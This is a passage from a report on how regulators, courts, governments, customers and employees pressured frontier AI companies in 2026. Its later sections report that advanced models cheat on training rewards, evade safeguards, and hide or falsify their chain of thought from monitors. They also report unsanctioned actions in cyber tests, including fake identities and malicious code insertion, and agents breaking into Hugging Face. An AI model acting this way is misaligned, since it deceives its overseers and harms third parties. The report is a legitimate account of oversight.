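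Europeans objected to being left out. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quoted Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, as saying that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model "to avoid competitive distortions". Anthropic seemed willing to give European banks access. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that, in late April, people familiar with the company's plans expected the banks to get the model within days or weeks, after security checks.

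The US government then intervened because officials feared such a capable hacking tool would spread too widely overseas, Payment Expert (2026) reports. The June export order against Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. By mid-July, Anthropic had begun supplying Mythos 5 to some organisations outside the United States. Only a few banks in Britain had access, mostly the local arms of American lenders, and the big British banks still had no date for getting it. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the model by September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

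The European Systemic Risk Board made the best case for wider access to the model. Banks depend on each other, so a poorly defended one endangers the rest, and limiting the model to certain countries or large institutions leaves weak points elsewhere. But every new user is another place from which the model's findings could leak, and the board itself expected criminals to obtain similar models eventually through leaks or theft.

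Whichever side is right, fear of the model made banks and their regulators press for more access. A bank that believes Anthropic's warnings has a strong reason to become a customer, so the company's caution attracted buyers as well as official praise. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, called Anthropic a good example of a responsible company, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

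### Medical advice from a general chatbot

In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention largely from what the company says about the product. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant can therefore usually stay outside the rules, even if the chatbot answers a question about chest pain much as a regulated symptom checker would. In 2016, Congress also excluded some wellness software and some tools for clinicians who can check the reasons behind a recommendation themselves.

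Companies describe their health products with medical device rules in mind. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to connect their medical records, but said that the service would support medical care without replacing it and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer is easy to write and doesn't change the answers users receive. It isn't a complete defence, because the FDA can also consider advertisements and other evidence of the company's intent. European device law also depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer states.

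Hospitals and banks that buy AI tools can ask for evidence that the tools work. When someone at home asks a chatbot about a rash, there is no such institution between them and the developer. Developers therefore face no pressure from regulated customers in the setting where patients have the least help judging the answer.

How much this matters depends on how good medical regulation is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from political theory. The table shows its ratings for the FDA's oversight of AI devices and for AI companies' voluntary commitments.

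| Criterion | What it asks | FDA | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do decisions come with public reasons that the people they bind could accept? | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences? | Strong | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, restrict or stop the AI system? | Strong | Strained |
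| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Adequate | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the lowest level that can make them effectively? | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Does oversight keep working when one part of it fails? | Strained | Failing |

The FDA did well because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. It also sensibly lets manufacturers agree in advance which updates they can make without a new review. A similar arrangement could suit AI models, which companies update often. The FDA's weak points were its checks after a device goes on sale, which depend heavily on manufacturers' own reports, and its workforce, which had shrunk by about 15%.

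Rost rated voluntary commitments badly because companies choose the risks, run the tests and interpret the results. But one person gave all the ratings, and Rost acknowledges that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases. The comparison also doesn't show that the FDA would do as well with a frontier model. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but 76% were for radiology and none used generative AI. A program that reads X-rays is far easier to oversee than one that will discuss any subject.

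The Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 two months after Rost argued that no institution could make a frontier company withdraw a model. By Rost's criteria, this would raise the score for corrigibility but not for legitimacy, because the order was private.

### Lawsuits over the deaths of young users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech and let most of the case go ahead, so the company had to prepare to defend the design of its product.

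The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged Adam to seek help. The claim about testing is unproven, but a court can order a company to hand over internal emails and test schedules, which most auditors of AI companies cannot do. A trial could therefore produce rare direct evidence of whether a company cut safety work short to meet a launch date.

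The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so the inquiry could not itself end in a fine, but the answers could lead to later cases.

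OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the Raine lawsuit. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. The lawsuits, the FTC's inquiry, press coverage and a new California law on companion chatbots all arrived within a few months, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could exclude them and keep most of its audience.

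Those changes were for children. Kirk and colleagues found that adults also grow attached to warm models, but an adult has no obvious grounds to sue over feeling sad when a conversation ends.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy as a test of liability

Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Garcia case and several others on undisclosed terms. Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. In early December it announced that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

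Investors in the next companion chatbot will have noticed that Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of children and no longer exists in its old form. But nobody has shown that the lawsuits caused its bankruptcy. The company had also closed its main product to teenagers, and it competed with general chatbots from much richer companies.

Much of the money had left the company before the first of these cases reached court. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology, bought out its investors and hired its founders, so the people who made the early design decisions had already profited from them. This is a small-scale example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Anyone with an unpaid claim has to share the company's remaining assets with its other creditors.

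The service will continue. American bankruptcy law usually lets a buyer take over a company's assets without its old debts, so the new owner probably won't have to pay for past harm. Character.AI says the accounts and data of under-18s won't transfer. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to selling users' chats.

Liability should work better against OpenAI or Google, which can pay damages to individual families. These cases also avoid several of the problems of litigating other AI harms, because the victim and the product are known and there is a written record of the conversation. A family whose hospital lost power in an AI-assisted cyberattack might have none of these.

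### The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic loosen its limits

In defence, the US government pressed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on the use of its model, Claude. In July 2025 the company signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for every lawful purpose.

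Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened either to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or to designate it a supply-chain risk. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation.

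The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose, since by the third quarter of 2026 the company earned that much in a little over a day. The designation was more serious because it restricted defence contractors' use of Claude, and many large companies do some work for the Pentagon. Officials had previously associated such designations with suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

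The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Bloomberg reported that in April a federal appeals court declined, for the time being, to pause the designation Anthropic had challenged there. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government could punish a supplier for refusing its terms.

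The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful weapons, because nobody voted to give a private company a veto over military operations. But a supplier that declines to sell for a particular purpose has no veto if the government can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with it within hours of the deadline. It is harder to judge whether existing law adequately limits AI surveillance. If it doesn't, "every lawful purpose" permits a great deal of surveillance.

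Anthropic's refusal is among the strongest evidence that a company can keep a safety commitment under pressure. Anthropic had set its limits before it knew what it would lose by keeping them, the government threatened it openly, and a rival took the business. The refusal later seemed to do little harm to its sales and brought it many new app users, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that in February.

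The case provides less evidence about releases. Anthropic was willing to lose one customer to keep a limit on how people use its models. But in the same week, it published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its broad promise to pause, so it no longer promised to do so if that meant falling behind competitors.

### Rivals, insurers and large customers

OpenAI gained from Anthropic's restrictions through its Pentagon agreement and, according to Payment Expert, by letting European financial institutions experiment with its technology while they waited for Mythos. OpenAI also copied some of Anthropic's restraint, in ways that still let it sell to the customers it most wanted. It said its Pentagon agreement had limits similar to Anthropic's, and it added clearer language on domestic surveillance after critics complained. In September it gave only selected testers access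 to Astra's full cyber abilities, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. A business without cover has more reason to ask its AI supplier to pay for accidents. But an exclusion for all generative AI applies no matter how careful the developer was. Insurers would do more for safety if they charged companies less for using better-tested models, but they would need to know which models those are.

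Large customers also have data that AI companies want. A major American financial firm, a large utility and a business software company turned down AI developers' requests for data because they feared training a future competitor, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). So large customers can refuse a frontier company when their own business is at stake. There seems to be no public example of a bank using the same leverage to demand safeguards for people who aren't its clients.

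### Which pressure changed conduct fastest

| Pressure | What a developer did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon deadline, February 2026 | Anthropic refused; OpenAI made its own agreement | Hours |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | OpenAI added parental controls | 34 days |
| Garcia lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | 13 months |
| Financial authorities' response to Mythos, from April 2026 | Anthropic gave briefings and slowly widened access | Weeks to months |
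| Medical-device rules | OpenAI disclaimed diagnosis and treatment | At launch |

Pressure over child safety led to the clearest product changes. Families could sue developers directly, and nobody wanted to defend a chatbot that had harmed a child. How quickly companies acted also depended on how much business they would lose. OpenAI could add parental controls without losing many users, whereas Character.AI took more than a year to close its main product to an entire age group. The timing doesn't prove that each lawsuit caused the change that followed it, particularly in the slower case.

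Pressure from finance built slowly, partly because supervisors had to act through the banks and partly because the banks' problem was larger than one supplier. Buch told banks to expect a long-term shift, not a risk "tied to any single tool". If Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos completely, banks would still have needed to prepare for the next model with the same capabilities, perhaps one with open weights. Supervisors therefore had good reason to work on the banks' defences first.

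But they could have done both if they had had authority over the developer. When the Commerce Department used such authority against Fable 5, Anthropic shut the model off the same day. Anthropic later restored it with more safeguards, including one that sends requests that trigger security controls to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). By contrast, the ECB gave its banks almost four months just to submit their plans.

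## What employees, former employees and other experts report

Some employees know how long their company's safety team had to test a model and who decided to release it, while a regulator or a court has to ask the company. These employees may also know whether colleagues feel free to argue for a delay, which the company is unlikely to write down.

In June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from warning the public. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. A few weeks earlier,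 reporters had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

### Why people left

Since then, several researchers have explained their departures in public.

| Person | Work | When they explained | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | Safety research at OpenAI | January 2025 | Competition pushes every company to speed up, and none has solved alignment |
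| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | Staff face constant pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research at OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT gives OpenAI a motive to exploit what users confide |
| Jacob Coxon | Research on training models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic | September 2026 | Both companies are racing to build self-improving AI |
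| David Robinson | Led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | October 2026 | OpenAI moves from launch to launch without enough care |

Robinson's complaint has the most to do with releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought no longer worked for more capable models. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. In that reply, it didn't dispute what Robinson said about the pace of launches. But he published his essay within a week of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so safety concerns had stopped at least one launch.

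Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow the company's own rules, but she feared that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give the company a growing reason to override those rules.

Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

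Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. A fine or a fall in sales can weaken the commercial motive, but a company that believes it must stay ahead of less responsible rivals for the public's sake might keep building even at a loss.

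*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards left both companies within about a week in February. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The closure is weaker evidence than the researchers' own explanations, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere.

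### The petition that executives signed too

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total includes 267 people who signed anonymously. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed. The first signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

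In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this one of the letter's strengths, and it probably helped attract signatories who disagree about when a slowdown will be necessary.

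The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. An employer can reply that junior employees who say such things don't see the whole business, but it can't say that about its own chief executive or chief scientist.

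But this is also convenient for an executive to say, because it puts the responsibility on rivals and governments. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, so it was not a staff revolt. Signing it committed nobody to change anything. In early September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had already begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Economic models of a race predict this combination of sincere concern and continued racing.

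The claim that nobody can slow down alone was too strong, at least for short delays. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training that summer, and Anthropic later postponed a whole training run by six weeks.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late November many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who also said that these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

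According to Mills' sources, more capable models get better at earning their training rewards by cheating, including by evading safeguards. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their chain of thought or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a company could run its usual tests, get good results and still not know whether the model was safe.

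Employees with direct knowledge of what releasing these models would mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. These fears are about future decisions, and the report doesn't describe any executive overruling a safety team to make money. It also refers to "many" employees without giving a number. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a tiny part of the workforce, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees.

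Independent evidence supports the claim about containment. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies already considered these models fit for at least some customers.

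OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Its spokesperson also mentioned a delay to the pretraining of a recent model. If this was the delay Amodei announced six days later, some investors could already have known about it, which makes the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement even harder to interpret.

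### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". CAIS gave three grounds, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

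- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a central advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge describes a real tension. Public documents largely support the second, although it is unfair of the statement to say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges in the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained. The third is partly right. Anthropic asked for less strict enforcement in SB 1047, but after legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to California's governor in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company's motive is open to dispute.

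The signatories include people who otherwise disagree about AI. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Others include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

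The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the view of one faction. But most have never worked at a frontier company, so they can't report firsthand how one decides to release a model, and winning a Fields Medal doesn't provide that knowledge. A few also have their own AI businesses, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

CAIS chose Anthropic because of the gap between its image and its conduct. That gap doesn't mean Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, and all three public audits put it first or second. Adler goes further than the statement. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". This view could be consistent with Anthropic's high scores if the company is both more careful than its rivals and closer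 to building something nobody can control.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan the company's general answer to its safety critics, which is that it is trying to create a race to the top on safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure", as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The six-week delay that followed gives this some support, though it was not a severe test.

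### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. Employees who think the company is handling the risks well have little reason to say so publicly, and some critics may have private grievances, such as being passed over for promotion. Former employees can also gain from their warnings. Adler, for example, now runs an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, and demand for such standards grows with concern about the companies.

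Employees' shares give them a financial reason not to criticize their company. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably have far more than recent ones. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the average holding by $4.4 million. Criticism from current employees like Hubinger and Marks, who could lose money by speaking, therefore deserves more weight than reassurance from their colleagues. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that these holdings could affect how staff approach safety decisions. If so, the people best placed to object to a release now have a much stronger reason not to.

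Surveys can reach people who would never resign or talk to a reporter. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. Hubinger's figure is therefore less extreme than it sounds. But people worried about AI may have been more willing to reply, the survey is four years old, and its questions were about the danger rather than whether companies keep their promises. A confidential survey of everyone who worked on a release would be more useful here. It could include questions about whether they had enough time to test the model and whether anyone had pressed them to change a conclusion.

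Confidentiality also limits what employees can say. They can usually talk about the culture and their own fears, but not about the results of a particular test or what managers said in a meeting. This may be why the testimony is mostly about the general pace rather than particular decisions.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers by barring frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. An employee can, for example, tell the attorney general when a company skipped a test, and the attorney general can then ask for the records.

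The protection has limits that signatories of the 2024 letter would recognise. It covers reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to journalists, so the public may learn nothing. It also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. A law also cannot easily protect employees from the fall in share price that their report might cause.

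### Whether keeping a model inside makes it safe

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed keeping the strongest models for internal use. Outsiders then couldn't jailbreak the models or use them to plan attacks, and companies wouldn't have to decide whether imperfect safeguards were good enough for millions of users. Mills reports that companies could still sell the models' capabilities through products for business, science or mathematics. Companies already get valuable results from unreleased models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

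This works well against misuse by customers but poorly against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in a test inside OpenAI. A thief can also steal the weights of a model that nobody sells. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models.

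Keeping models internal would also leave much of the commercial pressure in place. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments still has to earn money from its best model, and the most profitable internal use may be to build the next one faster. That would speed up the process that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools to control. A few companies would also have abilities that nobody else could buy, study or defend against.

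Releasing a model lets outsiders find its faults, a safety benefit that this proposal would give up. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and readers of Fable 5's safety document found its hidden downgrades just as quickly. If a company never releases a model, the public may learn of a fault only when an employee speaks out or after the model has broken into someone else's computers.
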